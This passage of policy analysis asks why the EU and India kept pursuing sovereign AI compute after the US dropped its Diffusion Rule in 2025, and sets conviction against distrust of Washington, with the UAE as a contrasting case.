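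The European and Indian attachment to sovereignty is the more important of the things that material pressure leaves unexplained. If fear of American limits had caused it, both should have relaxed when Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which removed the planned caps on India and 17 EU members. Instead, the EU raised its planned gigafactories from five to seven, and India's pool of chips kept growing. This looks like conviction, but distrust of Washington could also explain it. Trump imposed tariffs on India that August and threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, so both had new reasons for distrust after the old one disappeared. The UAE had at least as much reason to worry about being cut off, but it tried to become a more trusted customer. It needed a licence for every large shipment, while the Europeans could complain about dependence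 and still receive their chips.
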